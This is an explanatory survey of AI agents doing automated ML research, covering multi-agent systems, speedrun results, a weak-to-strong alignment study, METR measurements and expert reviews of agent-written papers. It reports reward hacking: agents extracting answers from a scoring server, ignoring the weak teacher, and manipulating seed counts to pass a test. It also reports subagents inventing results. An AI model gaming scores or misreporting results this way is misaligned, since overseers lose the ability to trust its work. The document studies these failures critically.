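A session can also use several agents with none in charge, as in AutoScientists, a system by Gao and colleagues. Three analysts propose experiments and six other agents run them, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents discuss possible directions on a shared forum, criticize each other's proposals and form teams around the most promising ones. In one run, the teams worked on architecture, the training schedule and the optimizer. Every agent can read a log of all results and the teams' lists of dead ends. When a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the discussion reopens and the agents may regroup.

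*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project at the bank Morgan Stanley, is more hierarchical. An agent called the Strategist proposes the experiments, and other agents, called Workers, are each given one task, to write, analyse or repair an experiment. Workers read a playbook in which the Strategist records what has worked and what has failed, but they don't communicate directly. An ordinary program, the Dispatcher, monitors the cluster through Slurm and assigns the next job to each free GPU. A typical campaign runs 50 experiments on four H100s, takes 12 to 48 hours, and costs $150–200 in model calls.

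In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at Meta, an ordinary program also selects the starting points for eight workers with one GPU each. The program keeps all earlier solutions and their scores. Whenever a worker finishes, the program gives it an earlier solution to improve, with better ones more likely to be chosen, or sometimes two solutions to combine. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), the workers differ only in this starting point. They run asynchronously, so a worker whose code finishes in minutes doesn't have to wait for one whose code runs for up to nine hours.

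Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle and compared its results with the human leaderboards. After 24 hours with Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs, AIRA2 did better than 71.8% of entrants on average. It did almost as well with four GPUs, at 71.2%, but dropped to 56.8% with one.

Extra GPUs helped much less when the workers could not build on each other's results. Eight independent workers reached 65.2% after 72 hours, about the same as a single GPU that could build on its earlier solutions (63.5%). With sharing, eight workers reached 76.0%. AutoScientists shows the same pattern on the autoresearch task, where lower scores are better. Agents without shared information reached 0.9833, and the full system reached 0.9777.

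The advantage of AutoScientists over a single agent is less clear. AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a score of about 0.978, and the single agent needed 65. But after 50 experiments, their scores differed by only 0.0013, less than two standard deviations of the noise. A longer test, in which both started from the same strong champion, gives better evidence. AutoScientists accepted 7 of 93 changes (one was only a new measurement of the starting champion) and reached 0.9730, while the single agent found no improvement in 100 attempts. On 24 biomedical tasks, AutoScientists' average leaderboard percentile was 74.4 and the single agent's was 66.1, with standard errors of 6 to 7 points.

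Adding agents does not always improve results. On the autoresearch task, teams of two, four and nine agents all ended within 0.0001 of each other, and a team of 14 did worse. Two GPUs made the experiments only 1.52 times faster, and four made them only 2.18 times faster, because the language models still took as long to respond.

AlphaLab shows how much such results can vary between sessions. Its main test was training a small language model within 20 minutes on a different dataset, so its scores aren't comparable with those from autoresearch. With GPT-5.2, AlphaLab reached 0.970 (lower is better), and a simple loop in the style of autoresearch reached 1.020. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 0.758. But when Hogan and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 experiments five times with the same inputs, the results ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, with an average of 0.994. The worst session was no better than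 the simple loop. The version without a playbook also scored 0.994, so this test does not show that the playbook helps.

### Agents that grade themselves

The longer an agent searches, the more it matters who computes the score. Earlier systems often got worse after many hours, and researchers blamed overfitting, meaning the agent had adapted its solutions too closely to the data used to choose among them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the problem by letting the agents in AIRA2 split the data and report their own scores. The agents' result on the Kaggle tasks was 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days on eight GPUs brought no improvement.

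They then fixed the split in advance, hid the answers from the agents and had a separate program compute every score. With this change the system reached 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. Using a third portion of the data to choose the final solution made little difference, which suggests that the agents had not overfitted the search data. The earlier decline seems to have come from noise and errors in the agents' own evaluations. A lucky split could make a poor solution look good, and the search would then build on it. In some cases a bug produced a perfect score, which no later solution could beat.

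### Is this just hyperparameter tuning?

Many of the improvements described here are new values for existing settings, known as hyperparameters. The best configuration that SkyPilot published consists entirely of such values. Classical AutoML programs can also tune hyperparameters, without calling a language model.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on autoresearch in March. Each had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and three attempts with different seeds. The classical methods could change 14 settings taken from the training file. Two of them, TPE and CMA-ES, did particularly well. TPE estimates which values are more common among good results than among bad ones. CMA-ES draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it gradually moves towards the better results.

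| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

An agent restricted to the 14 settings did worse than random search. It barely moved from its starting point, which scored about 0.991. When agents could edit the code, the result depended on the model. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 falls short of TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so the two effectively tied. In Centaur, the best method, CMA-ES proposes settings for every run, and in 30% of the runs a language model sees the proposal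 and may replace it. The model contributes knowledge that CMA-ES lacks, such as which batch sizes suit a GPU.

These agents had no tools and could not search the literature, so we can learn little from the study about full research agents. But it shows that beating an untuned baseline is weak evidence of research ability, since TPE, a hyperparameter search algorithm, can do that too.

Karpathy responded to the comparison with AutoML by saying that an agent can write arbitrary code. Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do go beyond tuning. The paper draws on 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days on up to 16 H100s. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in the results, and tuning within an architecture only 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score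 was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 94% shows that the architectures differed greatly in quality, which would be true no matter who or what chose them. Li's formal description of the search also lists the available components, including six networks for extracting features and five for processing them over time. A classical algorithm can also search such a list, but Li did not test one from scratch. TPE only chose among configurations that the agents had already produced.

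The evidence that agents do more than tune settings is stronger for tasks that produce new code. AlphaLab with GPT-5.2 wrote GPU programs for basic operations that ran 4.4 times faster on average than the output of PyTorch's compiler, and searching a list of settings could not have produced such programs. In traffic forecasting, AlphaLab's versions of known models beat the published results, but Hogan and colleagues attribute this to tuning. In one AutoScientists session, some accepted changes were new values for existing settings, but the first changed the order of operations in the network's attention mechanism, which the single agent never proposed in its 100 attempts.

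## What do agents do well when success is a single number?

A fixed score lets an agent test any idea without asking anyone whether it worked. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28. In August 2026 Prime Intellect used the speedrun to compare 18 models in 153 sessions, which the company believes is the first public experiment of its kind at that scale. The best agent closed most of the gap between the baseline and the human record, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

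### The speedrun experiment

Each agent had a computer with eight H200 GPUs, the training script, a rulebook and a short statement of the goal. It was told that a better method existed, but it had no internet access and had to find every improvement itself. Prime Intellect started at least three sessions for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. The table gives some of the results.

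| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Length of session (days) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 3,290 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
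| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Human record | – | 2,600 | – | 100% |

The last column shows how much of the distance between the baseline and the human record the agent covered. For Fable 5 this is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

Both ends of this scale are a little uncertain. The contest's organizers had not yet accepted the claimed human record. They had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. If the human entry also needed 40 extra steps to pass that test, Fable 5's share would be about 87%.

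Extra time helped a great deal. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and took more than a week to save another 284. But extra time explains only part of the ranking, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 also lead when every model gets the same number of hours, experiments or output tokens.

Small differences in the table could be chance. Two sessions with the same model and scaffold typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. The 224-step difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be chance.

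### What the acceptance rule implies about noise

The threshold for a record is an average loss of 3.27859 over eight fixed seeds, which is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier sessions had manipulated it to pass the statistical test.

Suppose that a recipe's true average loss is exactly 3.28, so that it does not deserve a record. If s is the standard deviation between seeds, the average of eight runs has a standard deviation of s/√8. A normally distributed value falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean about once in a thousand times. The margin therefore corresponds to

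3.09 · s / √8 = 0.00141, which gives s ≈ 0.0013

The difference between two runs of the same recipe with different seeds will then have a standard deviation of about 0.0018. An agent that tries each idea once can't reliably detect an improvement smaller than that, and by the second day most of the remaining improvements are probably small.

### What separated strong models from weak ones

Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas. According to Prime Intellect, they differed in how carefully they tested those ideas and in what they concluded from the results.

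The rulebook's estimate of the noise was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 sessions, the agent measured the noise itself, and these sessions were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 sessions, the agent also discovered that two runs with the same seed give slightly different losses, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. The rulebook had deliberately left this out. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can train the old and the new recipe on one seed, which cancels much of the seed's effect, and detect a smaller difference with the same amount of compute. Stronger models may simply do more of everything, including measuring noise, but this paired comparison is useful either way.

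Strong models also retested changes that had failed, since a change that does nothing for one recipe may help after other parts of the recipe have changed. Opus 5 went back to a setting called β₂, which controls how long the sizes of earlier gradients influence the optimizer, and set a record with a new value. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that had each made the result worse on their own. One late retest saved 31 steps.

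After adding an improvement, the strongest agents also retested changes that had once helped, removing them one at a time and dropping those that no longer contributed. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalization step had made them useless.

Weaker models gave up on whole families of ideas after one seed, discarded gains too small to set a record by themselves, and rejected ideas when the fault was a bug in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling errors.

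Some agents built small simulations to find out why an idea had failed. Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, when ordinary recipes reached about 3.31. It then ran SOAP on a toy problem with a known solution and saw that the updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, so they made hardly any progress. The agent traced this to a bug in its own implementation, which carried statistics over incorrectly from one coordinate system to another. Fixing the bug lowered the loss to 3.57, still far too high, and the agent then dropped SOAP.

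A simulation can also be misleading. Muon, the optimizer in the baseline, adjusts each update so that it is about equally strong in all directions. It does this with an approximation that leaves some unevenness. In simulation, Kimi K3 found coefficients that made the strengths almost perfectly equal, but in training the loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890. If each figure comes from a single run, the difference is only slightly larger than the noise between seeds, but the new coefficients still did not bring the improvement the agent expected.

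### Good results without new methods

The successful recipes combined better scaling of the updates, limits on the size of weights and updates, learning rates that stay high for longer, and averaging of the weights near the end of training. All of these resemble published methods. This lack of novelty surprised Prime Intellect, which could not tell whether it reflects a limit of the models or the nature of the speedrun.

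The speedrun may well be part of the reason. It rewards any reduction in steps, so refining a known technique is usually safer than developing a new one. Lack of access to the literature is a less likely explanation. Prime Intellect gave agents a paper-search tool in a few sessions, and they seemed slightly more creative without it.

How agents compare with humans also depends on which human progress they are measured against. Prime Intellect cites a related test by the company Intology, in which agents with about 2.7 days on eight H100s and no internet recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months. This result and the 82% figure come from different set-ups, so they do not show that agents improved.

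### Mapping a set of options

An agent can also use a score to find out when a method works, which may be more useful than a new record. In Zimmer and colleagues' quantization project, for example, the agent studied GPTQ, a widely used method.

GPTQ works through each weight matrix one column at a time. It rounds the weights in a column, then adjusts the columns it has not yet processed to compensate for the rounding error. If W is the original matrix, Ŵ the rounded one and X a sample of the layer's inputs, GPTQ tries to minimize

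‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

This measures how much the rounding changes the layer's output. Only the columns rounded later can compensate for a column's error, so the order matters. Act-order, a 2023 variant, starts with the columns whose errors affect the output most.

The agent first worked out mathematically why the order matters and checked its formulas on small matrices. It then compared seven orderings, first on single matrices and then on complete models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Yi). The perplexity reductions already mentioned, from 0.1% on Gemma to 74% on Llama, are for four bits per weight. Perplexity on Llama had been almost four times as high before the reordering, so the reordering mainly prevented a serious failure there. No ordering was best everywhere. At three bits, some orderings that also accounted for the size of the rounding error beat act-order on certain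 models.

A person could have done the same comparison, but the work is tedious. The agent ran the evaluations in parallel on four GPUs. Many of its more elaborate ideas failed because GPTQ's compensation step already removes the correlations they were meant to exploit.

The project nearly missed its best result on Llama. In group quantization, a group of weights shares one scale factor, which sets the spacing of the values they can be rounded to. The agent's code computed all the scale factors from the original weights at the start. But GPTQ adjusts later groups to compensate for earlier errors, so the old scales no longer fitted by the time it reached those groups. This caused the perplexity of 437 mentioned earlier. The agent investigated the failure, computed each scale from the adjusted weights instead, and got 9.22.

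Another agent in the same paper looked for line properties that give a power network with seven nodes, all connected to each other, as many operating states as possible. An earlier group had published a fast way to count these states. Random sampling of 1.4 million settings found at most 120 states, whereas the agent's targeted search found a setting with 192. Others can check this count by solving the network's equations for that setting. The result proves that the maximum is at least 192, but the true maximum remains unknown.

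### Agents against human researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026) directly compares agents with people on a problem from AI safety research. The agents had to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Let w be the weak model's accuracy, c the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s its accuracy after training with the method being tested, which may not use correct labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

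PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in an isolated environment. They shared results on a forum, exchanged code and sent their predictions to a separate server for scoring. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method scored 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

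This comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could invent methods, while the people only tuned existing ones. They could also submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time, so the test set was no longer an independent test. Some agents exploited this by trying many seeds, keeping the best model and using it to train the next one.

The different starting directions helped considerably. Without them, all nine agents soon settled on similar ideas, but still scored almost three times as high as the people. A fixed workflow of planning, coding, testing and analysis made the results worse, because agents rushed into full experiments before checking whether an idea's basic assumption held. Most of the detailed rules that Zimmer and colleagues recommend concern what counts as evidence and leave the choice of experiment to the agent, so they conflict with this finding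 less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues also observed the workflow's effect in development runs, not in a full test.

### When the score can be gamed

The agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In the mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. In the programming version, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge.

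They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions twice, changing only its answer to one question, and the version with the higher score contained the correct answer. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team fixed the environment. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours. A person should therefore examine how an agent obtained a high score.

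### What failed to transfer

The team then applied two of the agents' best methods to other tasks, changing only their settings. Both worked on mathematics, but only one helped with programming.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | – | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The second-best method relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for programming. But even the score of 0.47 was twice that of the best human-tuned method.

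A test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced an improvement of only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used there as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the test shows little about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of reading the large model's preferences caused the weak result. They also note that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

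A later project had much more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents using Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or inventing facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

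The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, then combined these shares using the geometric mean:

score = (g₁ · g₂ · … · gₙ)^(1/n)

If a method achieves half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, its score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. This scoring rule makes it hard to succeed by exploiting one test.

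For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. For other projects, a single number is therefore safer when it combines several different tests and someone keeps another test hidden from the agents.

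Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

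The agents' ten winning methods also lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A check was supposed to reject any method that damaged the model's general abilities, but it could reliably detect only large losses. These methods passed because a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant.

The team also tried a much larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for it in about 60 hours. The trained model scored 65% on an automated behaviour test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had optimized its data against this kind of test, so the 65% may be somewhat inflated. The result is still a clear advance on the inconclusive trial with Sonnet 4.

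### How recent this is

Shortly before, agents were much less reliable on scored tasks. *ResearchGym*, from February 2026, contains five research problems from 2025 papers. For each problem, an agent receives the paper's data, baselines and scoring program, but not its new method, and has to beat the baselines. An agent using GPT-5 did so in only 1 of 15 sessions. On average, it produced valid results for 26.5% of the required sub-tasks, and its progress usually stopped after about nine hours.

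The one successful session also beat the published method, but only on average across two versions of the metric. It scored 0.589 on one version, compared with 0.463 for the published method. On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573).

Lack of ideas was not the main problem. In one experiment, the agent received a short description of the method that had worked in the original paper, and it still failed to beat the baselines. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea and planned to train a generator to supply extra practice data. The generator never produced any data, and the agent scored 71, compared with about 4,100 in the paper.

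Newer models at the time had similar difficulties. Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged 62% of the published results, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 24%. These agents had at most 24 hours and one GPU, so their results can't be compared directly with the week-long sessions on eight GPUs in August. Still, the agents in February failed mostly at execution, where Prime Intellect found the strongest models of the summer much better than the others.

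### METR's measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, expanded the tests to include tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

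The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. For example, a horizon measured at 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

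Everyday research may also be harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier.

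METR has also tried to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. This index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models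 from other companies, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the full argument. The estimate also covers a whole company in which people and AI systems work together. It suggests AI makes research faster when goals are clear, but does not show how much an agent can do by itself.

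Some of METR's new tests require judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the August study of six-day sessions on open-ended questions, was not surprised that models fall short on such tasks.

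## How well do agents do when the research question is open?

When a research question is open, an agent has no score to optimize and must judge for itself which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle them and when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues gave two agents open-ended questions in the summer of 2026. The agents did all the programming and experiments without help, but experts clearly rejected both resulting papers.

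### The shadow evaluations

The questions came from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its main advantages are that an agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and that the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

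The first question, called Personas, was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second, called TabPFN, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they have seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy drops.

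Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 in model credit, additional GPU credit, its own computer and full internet access. The agents originally had five days. Both submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "weak reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time, so the team gave them a sixth day. The team's two other interventions were fixing a bug in OpenClaw and asking for a more readable rewrite.

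| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went better than expected. Before the runs, nine of the eleven co-authors who answered the question predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but this did not happen. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The two agents used hundreds of GPU-hours on real experiments. The co-authors had put the chance of a paper rated at least "weak accept" at a median of 30%.

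In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no useful signal exists. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead recommended an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes in the data.

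The alarm was not new either. The agent's paper described it in two inconsistent ways. According to Nguyen, one description exactly matches a method by Guillory and colleagues, and the other is part of a method by Pouget and colleagues. The agent had evidently found the Pouget method, because its paper named it as the source of the statistical test, but it still listed the alarm as its own contribution.

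Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, but the agents' papers included little of that reading. The agent's TabPFN paper had 36 references, compared with 69 in the original authors' paper, and its Personas paper had 16, compared with 52. A short reference list alone proves nothing, but Nguyen's criticism suggests that an agent can find the right earlier paper and still misjudge how that paper affects its own claim.

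The Personas paper did better on originality. Its reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, considered the approach new, though built mainly on previous work. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, and Africa was interested in the agent's finding that training on the style of such answers alone did not. The main result was weaker, because changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique once the agent compared the two fairly. Africa also objected that the agent's way of measuring traits was close to circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

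### Five ways the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures in the logs: the agents judged poorly what makes research publishable, responded uncreatively to problems, failed to backtrack, had a poor sense of time and money, and gradually lost track of their instructions.

The Personas agent showed this poor judgment. It had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. A quick test of the first method gave some positive results, and after five hours the agent stopped exploring and ignored the other two.

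When an experiment or a review exposed a weakness, the agents rarely found a better experiment. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in "weak reject". The agents mostly responded to such reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. By the end, the Personas agent's own reviewer complained about "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

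Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within the first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never changed direction after that and wrote a paper on why the task could not be done. It could have started a subagent, a second copy of the model with an empty context window, to take a fresh look at the problem. The agents routinely used subagents for other work but rarely for this.

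They also left more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper yet again. The team suspects that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work far more slowly.

Finally, the agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

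The first three failures reinforce each other. An agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset and dropped it when the result was poor. It did the same with the next ones, abandoning good ideas too early, until only a weak, unambitious idea was left. It then kept that idea to the end, when it should have dropped it sooner.

The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they listed the fatal ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. It is still unclear how well these reviewers can judge research. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

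The agents were at least honest. The team found no significant reward hacking in the logs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. This looks like progress over an earlier project, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three of that project's four research ideas failed, and it lists declaring success despite obvious failure as a common fault.

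### A second model, and the limits of the evidence

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold made for that model, to test whether OpenClaw was the problem. If the agent stopped early, a program sent it a new AI review and made it continue.

This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money on one hypothesis after another before it started to scale up a solution. The experiments were again too small, the paper contained no new contribution, and some figures were badly formatted. The agent did improve on the first two agents by finding and using a real dataset whose contents had changed over time or between sources, whereas they had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

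The study covers only two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, had answered the same questions themselves, and knew that an AI had written the papers. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers and preferred ideas that resembled their own. Africa's review may show the same preference. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper".

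This bias probably did not decide the outcome. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so they were not simply penalizing a different approach. Anyone can also check several of the main complaints, such as the overlap with work by Guillory and colleagues or the agents' decision that something was impossible after a few failed attempts.

The task may have contributed to that conclusion, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The team also acknowledges its prior views. Some core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or became locked into an early belief.

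Newer models have also come out since then. Anthropic restricts what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model. The team plans follow-up experiments on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. One later result suggests that newer models still have trouble with work that has no simple score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

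### 936 agents and few new ideas

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote 936 studies. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives a detailed account. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so others could check the results by running the code.

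Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about 2.0 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.1 higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence. They scored 0.4 lower for novelty and 0.3 lower for significance.

The agents' overall advantage in these ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were not rated significantly differently from the human ones. The two raters also read only the text of the papers. This is a reason to distrust their ratings, because all 21 text-only judge set-ups that the study tested failed a simple check in which the words of a text had been scrambled.

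The difference was much larger in a second comparison, which counted the papers' contributions. It covered the agents' biggest research topic, continual learning, which means training a model on new material without making it forget the old.

| Share of papers that … | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
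| proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies went no further than diagnosing a problem in a test environment the agents had built. When agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts", which fits this count better than it fits the small difference in the ratings.

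However, the comparison favors the human papers, which had all been accepted at leading conferences that select for new contributions. The agents' studies had gone through no such selection. A random sample of human preprints would probably score below 90%. The gap is so wide that selection is unlikely to explain all of it, but the true difference between agents and ordinary researchers may be smaller than it appears.

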